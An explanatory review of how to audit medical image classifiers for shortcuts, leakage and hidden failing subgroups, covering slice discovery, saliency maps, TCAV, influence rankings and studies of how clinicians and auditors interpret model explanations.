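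Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combine more than 20 such detectors in one software package. Auditors shouldn't just count alarms, because in the paper's tests three of the detectors raised an alarm every time on artificial data with no shortcut. On embeddings of chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, six to eight of 13 detectors flagged the patient's sex. Without those three, the count was three to five of ten. The user also has to name the attribute to test, so somebody must already suspect it.

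### Leakage

Data leakage is training a model on information that won't be available when it makes its predictions. One form is a variable that records the answer or something that follows from it. For instance, a model meant to predict sepsis might use antibiotic orders that doctors place only once they suspect sepsis. A physician can find such variables by going through all the model's variables and asking when staff fill in each one.

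Leakage can also happen when developers split the data. The chest X-ray collection CXR14 contains 112,120 films from 30,805 patients, so many patients appear several times. If developers randomly assign 80% of films to training, then for a test film from a patient with four films, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) that at least one of the other three is in the training set. The model can then do well partly by recognising the patient. *More slices, less truth* reports that papers that split medical images at random usually give accuracies above 95%, while papers that keep each patient's images on one side of the split give 60% to 90%. These papers cover different tasks, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Auditors can check for this leakage without medical knowledge by looking for patient numbers that occur in both sets.

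### The stages of a medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues divide their audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They demonstrate it on a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

In scoping, the auditors establish what the model is for. If this model gives a positive result, the patient is admitted under the orthopaedic team and has more imaging if necessary. The hospital hopes that patients will reach surgery sooner.

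In the mapping stage, auditors list what could go wrong and rank the risks. In the hip audit, the auditors scored each risk from 1 to 4 for severity, where 4 means possible injury or death, and from 1 to 4 for frequency, where 1 means at most once in six months and 4 means several times a day. They left out the usual third score, for how easily staff would notice the failure, because staff would have had trouble noticing most of the failures. Liu and colleagues also suggest drawing a causal diagram at this stage, so that auditors know which variables to collect.

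For artifact collection, the hip auditors gathered the model, its validation and test images, saliency maps for those images, and documents on its design and earlier tests.

In testing, the auditors reviewed the X-rays the model had got wrong and noticed that many showed abnormal bones or joints, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, which deforms bone. But such abnormalities might have been just as common in the X-rays overall. To find out how often the model failed on these patients, they labelled all the hips with abnormal bones or joints, including those the model had got right. The error rate was 50% in this group and 2.5% overall.

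In the reflection stage, the auditors decide what to do. Here they recommended more monitoring and, if the problem was confirmed, excluding patients with deformed hips from the model's intended use. Exclusion works only if staff can identify these patients before running the model on their X-rays. It may also leave them with worse care than other patients, which Liu and colleagues count as a drawback.

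### Chest drains and other hidden subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for cases where a class contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may do badly. In their best-known example, a radiologist reviewed the false positives and false negatives of a classifier trained on CXR14 and found that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. Zech and colleagues had warned that a model relying on chest drains could miss these untreated patients.

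The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and 80% had one. The classifier's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It did worse on untreated cases, which can be fatal, than on treated ones, which are usually harmless. The overall score hid this because most of the patients already had a drain.

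An auditor can easily overlook that a set of errors includes no cases with drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that the method depends on the auditor recognising the pattern, and that it can easily miss rare subsets even when the model does very badly on them.

Experts can instead decide in advance which subsets matter and measure the model's performance on each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994, using a radiologist's labels for the location and appearance of 643 fractures. The classifier found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures and 90.0% of subtle ones. About seven of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the sample.

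Subgroup tables are also the standard way to look for unequal performance between groups of patients. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* compared a pneumonia classifier's results for men and women on a balanced test set, with the same decision threshold for both. The differences were modest, but specificity was higher for men, so healthy women were more likely than healthy men to get a false alarm.

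An auditor who makes enough of these comparisons will find some differences that are due to chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Liu and colleagues therefore treat poor performance in a subgroup as a tentative finding to confirm in a larger sample.

A table can also only cover attributes that somebody has recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which proposes a method for finding subgroups when records are incomplete, points out that the attributes available to developers are not always the ones that matter clinically. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that clinical records omit many properties of the image signal that can make a model fail.

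### How algorithms group errors

Slice discovery algorithms search for subsets of data where the model makes many errors, without anyone specifying which attributes to check. Each subset, or slice, should also be coherent, so that a person can describe what its members have in common. The algorithms normally use held-out data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that this is because deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, leaving few errors there to group.

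Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, in which they divided the classifier's embeddings of all test images in a class into two to five clusters by similarity and compared the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster, so a person looking at both would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. The method did not work on the bone X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, even though the classifier did much better on images with hardware.

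Domino, from *Domino* (2022), takes the errors into account while it forms the groups. It starts with embeddings from a separate network, such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several overlapping groups. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, write the quantity that the fit maximises as

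Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) · [ P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) ]^γ

Here uᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its correct label, ŷᵢ the model's prediction and Sⱼ the j-th group. The factor P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) favours groups of similar images. The factors in square brackets favour groups whose images have the same label and the same prediction, such as melanomas that the model classified as benign. A larger γ gives more weight to the factors in brackets. Domino then returns the groups in which labels and predictions differ most.

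PlaneSpot, from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), compresses the audited model's own embeddings of the images to two dimensions and adds the model's confidence as a third. It then fits a mixture model to group the images, and ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A group of 200 images with 60 errors scores 0.3 × 60 = 18, just above a group of 20 images with 18 errors, which scores 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

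*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so the model's own embeddings may place images close together even when they differ in how a machine acquired them. This should be less of a problem for shortcuts, because the network's final layer must still contain, in some form, whatever the answer depends on.

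### Whether people describe slices correctly

A slice is a set of images, and somebody has to work out what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do this correctly. The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For each kind, they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four random sets of errors as a baseline, for a total of 60 slices.

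The participants were 15 computer science students with some training or work experience in machine learning. Each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, the student saw 20 images, wrote a hypothesis describing a group of images on which the model does badly, and marked the images that fitted the description. The students wrote 180 hypotheses in total, three for each slice.

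To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to search for images that matched the description and confirmed the matches by eye. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical images of the same object. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses and dropped the other 44. Requiring 15 images tends to exclude rare groups, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to find.

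Of the 136 hypotheses, 70 were correct, or 51%. The results by method were as follows.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Images fitting the student's description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

The percentages have standard errors of about seven or eight points, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's slices were as easy to describe as Domino's, but there is only weak evidence that they led to more correct hypotheses than random errors did.

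How well a description fitted its slice did not predict whether the description was correct (the rank correlation was 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the algorithms pick out the model's errors. Suppose a model recognises giraffes equally well with or without zebras nearby. An algorithm could still collect the few pictures with zebras in which the model failed. The description "giraffes with zebras" would then fit the slice perfectly but wrongly imply that the model does worse when zebras are nearby.

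The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from the algorithms, and each gave a different description for 30%. In one of the slices they agreed on, the model failed to detect broccoli on pizza.

The check is approximate. In a small trial with five descriptions, the model's accuracy on matching images was 47% with one search method and 30% with another, although the main findings held under every version Johnson and colleagues tried. The matching images also came from the same test collection as the slices, so a correct hypothesis identified a weakness within that collection but did not predict a failure elsewhere.

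These students were not the kind of subject experts an audit relies on. The study used things anyone can recognise, such as giraffes, so it did not test whether a radiologist who knows what a chest drain is for would do better with slices of X-rays. Johnson and colleagues think that clinicians might interpret slices differently. The low rate of correct hypotheses is still a good reason for any auditor to measure the error rate on the whole group before reporting a defect, as the hip auditors did.

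### Newer tools

Much of the work since then tries to make slices easier to interpret. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) found it hard to tell from Domino's sample images which concept defined a slice, and instead searches along attributes people chose beforehand. *CB-SLICE* (2026) builds slices from a model's scores for named concepts. It can separate errors where the model misjudged a concept from errors on rare combinations of concepts that the model judged correctly. It needs a list of concepts in advance, so an expert who leaves one out may miss the corresponding slice.

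Liu, Bhatia and Fetit extended Domino to use radiology reports and image metadata, and tested it on planted defects. In one test, they trained pneumothorax classifiers on data where support devices such as tubes mostly appeared in patients without a pneumothorax, the reverse of the chest-drain case. Of the ten most typical images in the best slice, between 54% and 64%, depending on the data they used, came from the group on which the classifier was failing. Among all errors, the share was already 47%. The words that best distinguished the slices from correctly classified images included "tube" and "line", which would have given a reader a useful hint.

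The gain was larger when the defect was too few side-view X-rays in the training data. The share rose from 30% without slicing to 91% with metadata alone, probably because the metadata record the view. When the defect was wrong labels, only about half of the versions beat the 67% achieved without slicing. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit did not ask people to read the slices, so their figures don't show how often an auditor would name the defect.

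Other recent tools have had small trials with machine-learning specialists. *HiBug2* (2025) asked four practitioners to compare it with an earlier version, and all four preferred the new one on every criterion. *VISLIX* (2025) had six experts in driver-assistance systems use its software for half an hour, then interviewed them. Preferences and interviews help in designing software, but Johnson and colleagues' results give reason not to treat a reader's satisfaction with a slice as evidence that its description is right.

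### Shortcuts that cause no errors

An error review can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut causes errors in the data under review. For example, suppose a skin-lesion classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 held-out photographs. In 50 of the photographs, a paper tag contradicts the label, and the classifier gets 45 of these wrong because it follows the tag. A dermatologist who reads 100 randomly chosen errors can expect to see about nine that the tag caused, which may be enough to notice a pattern. A dermatologist who reads only 20 can expect to see about two, and has a 15% chance of seeing none.

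Now suppose the tag agrees with the label more often, while the classifier relies on it just as much and makes the same 455 other errors.

| Photographs where the tag contradicts the label | Errors caused by the tag | All errors | Expected number in a review of 100 errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 45 | 500 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | about 460 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 455 | 0 |

In the last row, the dermatologist could read every error and find nothing wrong with the tag. The classifier's accuracy has also risen slightly, from 95% to 95.45%, although it would do just as badly at a clinic that uses tags for something else. A subgroup table would show the problem in the first row, where the classifier is wrong on 90% of the photographs where tag and label disagree and on 4.6% of the rest, but the last row has no photographs where they disagree. Slice discovery can't help either, because it only regroups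 existing errors. In the tests by Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, the failing group always made up at least 20% of the test images.

The radiologist discovered the model's reliance on chest drains because a fifth of the pneumothoraces in the test set had no drain. If the test set had contained only patients already treated with drains, there would have been no missed cases without drains to examine, and the model would have appeared better than it was.

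Unlike a review of errors, a review of the training data includes photographs the model classifies correctly, so a dermatologist may notice that every malignant lesion has a tag and no benign one does. That is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't establish one, since a classifier that relied on the lesion could give the same answers on all these photographs. To find out whether the classifier uses the tag or the lesion, the auditors have to examine explanations of its answers, or remove the tag from a photograph and see whether the answer changes.

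## Reading explanations of the model's predictions

Even when a shortcut causes no errors, an explanation of the model's answers may reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested three common kinds of explanation: feature attribution, concept scores and rankings of influential training examples.

### What the auditor sees

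Feature attribution methods produce saliency maps, also called heatmaps. The auditor picks an image and a class, such as "malignant", and the brightest pixels in the heatmap are those that mattered most to the model's score for that class. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added, and integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

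Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the model's output. It works backwards through the network. Each unit passes its relevance R to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_i z_ij ) × R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 2 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 1.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second.

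A heatmap shows which pixels influenced a prediction, but not which of their features mattered. If it highlights a lesion, the model may have used the lesion's colour, its border or a faint trace of surgical ink.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) starts from a concept that the auditor chooses, such as a hospital tag. The auditor collects images with and without tags, runs them through the model and records the activations, which are the numbers that one layer of the network produces. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and its weights give a direction v that stands for "tag". For each image of a class, the software calculates

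sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · v

An image's sensitivity to the concept "tag" is positive if making its activations slightly more tag-like would raise the class score. The TCAV score is usually the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. The auditor sees a bar chart with one bar per tested concept, so the chart omits any concept that nobody thought to test.

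For an influence ranking, the auditor picks a test image and sees the training images that most affected the model's loss on it, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The usual method estimates how the loss on test image x_t would change if training gave slightly more weight to training image x_i:

influence = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the top-ranked images for a tagged X-ray all have tags too, the model may be relying on the tag. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed them on a linear model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs were highly correlated (0.87), but strictly speaking, the ranking explains the linear model rather than the network.

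### Huskies, wolves and a clever horse

In the best-known success, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers then showed ten photographs, with the classifier's answers, to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduces, and answered the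 same questions again. LIME alters an input many times, fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the answer, and displays the parts of the input with the largest weights.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students judged the whole model, as in an audit, and their judgments changed a lot. But no group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from being asked again. All the students also judged the same bad classifier, so the experiment can't show how many would have lost trust in a sound one.

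*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) returned to huskies and wolves, this time with a comparison group, and measured instead how well people could predict the biased classifier's answers. Three attribution methods, including SmoothGrad, helped significantly. In the same paper's test on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, none of the methods helped people understand a model's failures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents these experiments again, adds that people given uninformative explanations predicted the classifier's answers less well than people given none.

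Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which of two classifiers would generalise better. Both classifiers labelled newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist. One had learned from the raw posts, whose headers and author names revealed the correct label. The other had learned from posts from which the researchers had removed many of the words that would not generalise.

| | Held-out newsgroup posts | Separately collected web pages |
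| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on raw posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw at most six posts, each with up to six highlighted words, and chose the classifier they expected to do best in the real world. They were good at picking the classifier trained on cleaned data with every explanation method tested, although the other scored higher on the held-out test. This result is encouraging because the experiment compared people's judgement with performance on new data. However, the workers saw the two classifiers side by side, so a highlighted author name in one column stood out against a highlighted "God" in the other. An auditor with a single model can't make this comparison.

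A second line of work is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers that both recognised horses well. LRP heatmaps of the newer one, a deep network, highlighted the horse and rider. Heatmaps of the older one mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Researchers had used the image collection, which held 9,963 pictures, for years without noticing the tags. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture sharply lowered the older classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed that classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

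Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small, uniform size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and show those groups to a person.

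The method found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. The heatmaps marked a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and a source tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and the other of wide ones.

It also found a shortcut in the deep network that the team had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of other pictures. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. When the team changed how the software padded the images, the network's output changed considerably.

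Padding is an easy case for this method because it is always at the edge of the image, so heatmaps that mark it look alike even when shrunk. Heatmaps that mark a chest tube would probably be harder to group, because the tube can lie almost anywhere in an X-ray. Lapuschkin and colleagues give examples of success but no success rate, so it is unclear how many shortcuts the method would miss.

Later work has tried to group explanations by meaning instead of position. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's answers, have audio-language models describe them, and use a language model to list the concepts that recur. They tested the method on data with and without planted correlations and report that it reliably found shortcuts, such as relying on laughter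 to detect applause.

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) look for unusual explanations and unusual concepts inside the network, and ask developers and domain experts to judge whether these are medically valid. Suppose an expert recognises band-aids in a few skin photographs as an artefact. The software then computes a concept direction for band-aids, as in TCAV, and ranks the other photographs by how far their activations point that way. The expert checks the highest-ranked ones, corrects the labels, and repeats. This lets an auditor quickly collect images that contain a suspected cue.

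### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder situation, in which the auditor does not know what to look for. They used X-rays of children's hands sorted into five bone-age groups, knee X-rays with arthritis grades from 0 to 4, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To plant a defect, they added a cue (a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands.

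Adebayo and colleagues used a *spurious score* to confirm that a model had learned the cue. They took images without the cue that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to the cue's class. For example, if the model classifies 100 hand X-rays as something other than "pre-puberty", and 90 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when a tag is added, the score is 0.9. They counted a model as defective if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. Their results therefore concern almost total reliance on a cue. A model that switches 30% of the time could still do a lot of harm, but it belongs to neither group.

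Pairs of heatmaps were compared using three measures, each on a scale where 1 means identical. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 counted as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

- The known-signal measure compares the defective model's heatmap of an image containing the cue with an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the defective and sound models' heatmaps of images without the cue. A high value means that the defective model looks normal.
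- The false alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps of images with the cue. A high value means that the sound model looks defective.

The results for the bone-age models were as follows. (Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.)

| | Tag: gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Blur: guided backpropagation |
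| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

An auditor who already suspected the tag and looked at tagged X-rays would have had a fair chance of seeing it marked in the explanations, but there was no fair chance of seeing the blur marked, even for an auditor who suspected it.

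But the heatmaps also marked tags that the model ignored. Adebayo and colleagues compared the sound models' heatmaps of tagged images with the ideal heatmap, which marks only the tag. The similarity was above 0.4 for every method and task. For dog breeds, the plain gradient's similarity was 0.76 for the sound model and 0.71 for the defective one, so a bright spot on a tag was no evidence that this dog classifier relied on it.

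The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged images do not reveal reliance on the tag. Yet three of the four methods had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. Most auditors couldn't use this difference, because they have only one of the models and an untagged image has no tag for a heatmap to highlight.

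Concept scores gave fewer false alarms. For the hands, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors examine to judge bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist, which served as the concepts. When the team added the planted cue to the list, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but did less well on the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the defective and sound models for any of the cues. Another method, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

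Influence rankings worked for all three cues if the auditor knew the cue and started from a test image that contained it. Under those conditions, more of the top-ranked training images contained the cue when the model was defective than when it was sound. However, another common check is the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, and a high share is supposed to be a good sign. The defective models scored higher on this check than the sound ones, so an auditor who relied on it would have been falsely reassured.

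Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were as follows.

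| | Sound model, not told | Defective model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Every kind of explanation lowered the defective model's median rating from 4 to 3 among people who had not been warned. They had become doubtful but had not rejected the model, since 3 is the middle of the scale. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores.

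The ratings of the sound model matter as much as those of the defective one. People who saw influential training images gave every model a 3, so the images made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. People who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the two models one point apart, even without a warning. Adebayo and colleagues call the explanations ineffective because nobody conclusively rejected the defective model. But an organisation that used only models with a median rating of 4 or more would have rejected that model. The median does not show, however, how many participants would have flagged each model on their own, which matters if an audit has only one or two auditors.

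### Why the snow was easier to find

Snow is visible, has an everyday name, and was in the photographs that the students saw. Two of the ten answers were also mistakes that pointed straight to it, and 12 of the 27 students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. The source tag on the horse pictures was also visible in the images under review. Adebayo and colleagues note that most earlier successes involved cues that the researchers already knew or suspected. The padding in the aeroplane pictures is an exception, but people had overlooked it until the clustering grouped the relevant heatmaps.

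An auditor's chance of seeing a cue depends heavily on how often it appears. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, an auditor who looks at ten at random has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only 1% had a tag, the chance would be 10% with ten pictures and 63% with a hundred.

This doesn't explain everything, because Adebayo and colleagues warned half of their participants about spurious signals, and the warned participants who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps still gave the defective model a 3. One possible reason is that LIME shows whole patches of a photograph, in which snow is easy to recognise, whereas SmoothGrad produces a scatter of bright points. The husky study also had only 27 participants, all trained in machine learning. The researchers asked them outright how the classifier told the animals apart, and that question may have helped them as much as the explanation did.

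### Clinicians who see explanations

None of these tasks needed specialist knowledge. A physician might do better than a student with medical images, since a student probably wouldn't know that bone density in a chest X-ray indicates the patient's age but not whether they have pneumonia.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested something close to this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients who had acute respiratory failure and made diagnoses. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that they worked in 13 American states and that each saw six AI predictions. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

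Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps that plainly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help the clinicians regain this accuracy.

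This is discouraging for expert audits, because the cue was in the image, the heatmap marked it, and the viewers knew enough medicine to object. But they were diagnosing one patient at a time, and nobody asked them whether a hospital should use the model. A physician who accepts one odd heatmap in a hurry might reject the model after seeing the same bones highlighted in 30 patients, though the study doesn't show whether that would happen.

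Other trials with clinicians also concern single cases, and some could not have revealed a defect. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 222 physicians reviewed chest X-rays with advice that was always correct. Marking the relevant region on the X-ray raised the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7% (p = 0.042). For radiologists the gain was 3.4%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Because none of the advice was wrong, the trial did not test whether physicians would notice bad reasoning.

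Heatmaps may add little even to ordinary diagnosis. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

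Explanations in words have had better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4, which newer language models have since surpassed. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the standard answer with little or no explanation.

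Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't clearly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the standard answer. They followed it 80% of the time when it came as a list of five possible diagnoses. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave the standard answer. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

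Experience protects people only partly against a model's wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment concerned single cases, but auditors can easily write down their own reading of each image before they see the model's answer, as a precaution against the same effect.

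Some evidence does favour explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites one in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting the AI's correct recommendations and rejecting its incorrect ones. The review also reports that clinicians sometimes relied too heavily on the AI when they found its explanations very reassuring.

Reassurance is a particular risk when developers adapt explanations to what experts expect. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, had a model that recommends insulin doses and a separate algorithm that explained its recommendations. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and engineers turned their objections into constraints on the explaining algorithm. They repeated this until the specialists agreed that the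 explanations matched medical common sense. In effect, the algorithm minimised

(misfit to the model's behaviour) + Σ_k λ_k × (violation of medical constraint k)

A larger λ_k makes the explanation fit accepted medical thinking more closely without changing the doses. This may be useful at the bedside, and junior clinicians did choose insulin doses more accurately with the system. But it makes the explanations unsuitable for an audit. If the model used a medically absurd reason, the constraints that the specialists had requested could remove it from the explanation, and the specialists would then approve a faulty model. Auditors should therefore ask whether anyone has tuned the explanations, and insist on seeing the untuned ones.

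The way explanations are presented can also mislead people who judge whole models. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which crowd workers reviewed a biased model's predictions of who would pass the bar exam, with explanations that contained different amounts of persuasive padding. As the title states, the padding led to unjustified support for the model. The workers' task was closer to an auditor's than that of Jabbour's clinicians, because they judged whether the model was fair and useful, but they were not specialists.

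### Choosing the explanation for the suspected cue

An audit should therefore start from a list of suspected cues, which can come from the review of the data and the errors. For each cue, the auditors need images that contain it. They should request the explanation for the class that the cue accompanies, even when the model predicted a different class. If tags accompany malignant lesions, for instance, they should request the heatmap for "malignant" on a tagged photograph. Adebayo and colleagues give this advice for visible cues, and the last two rows of the table below extend it to other cases.

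| Suspected cue | What to show | On which inputs | What suggests reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small visible object, such as a tag or chest drain | Heatmap for the class that the object accompanies | Images with the object, including some whose label contradicts it | The heatmap marks the object, and the answer changes when someone removes it |
| Visible pattern, such as stripes | TCAV score for the pattern and that class | Sets of images with and without the pattern | The score stays high when the concept classifier is trained again |
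| Difference that is hard to see, such as blur | Influential training images | Test images that have the blur | Blurred images are more common at the top of the ranking than in the class as a whole |
| Nothing in particular | Groups of similar heatmaps | All images of a class | An expert cannot justify what one of the groups has in common |

The comparison in the third row matters because, if every training image of the class is blurred, any ranking dominated by that class will contain mostly blurred images, whether or not the model relies on blur.

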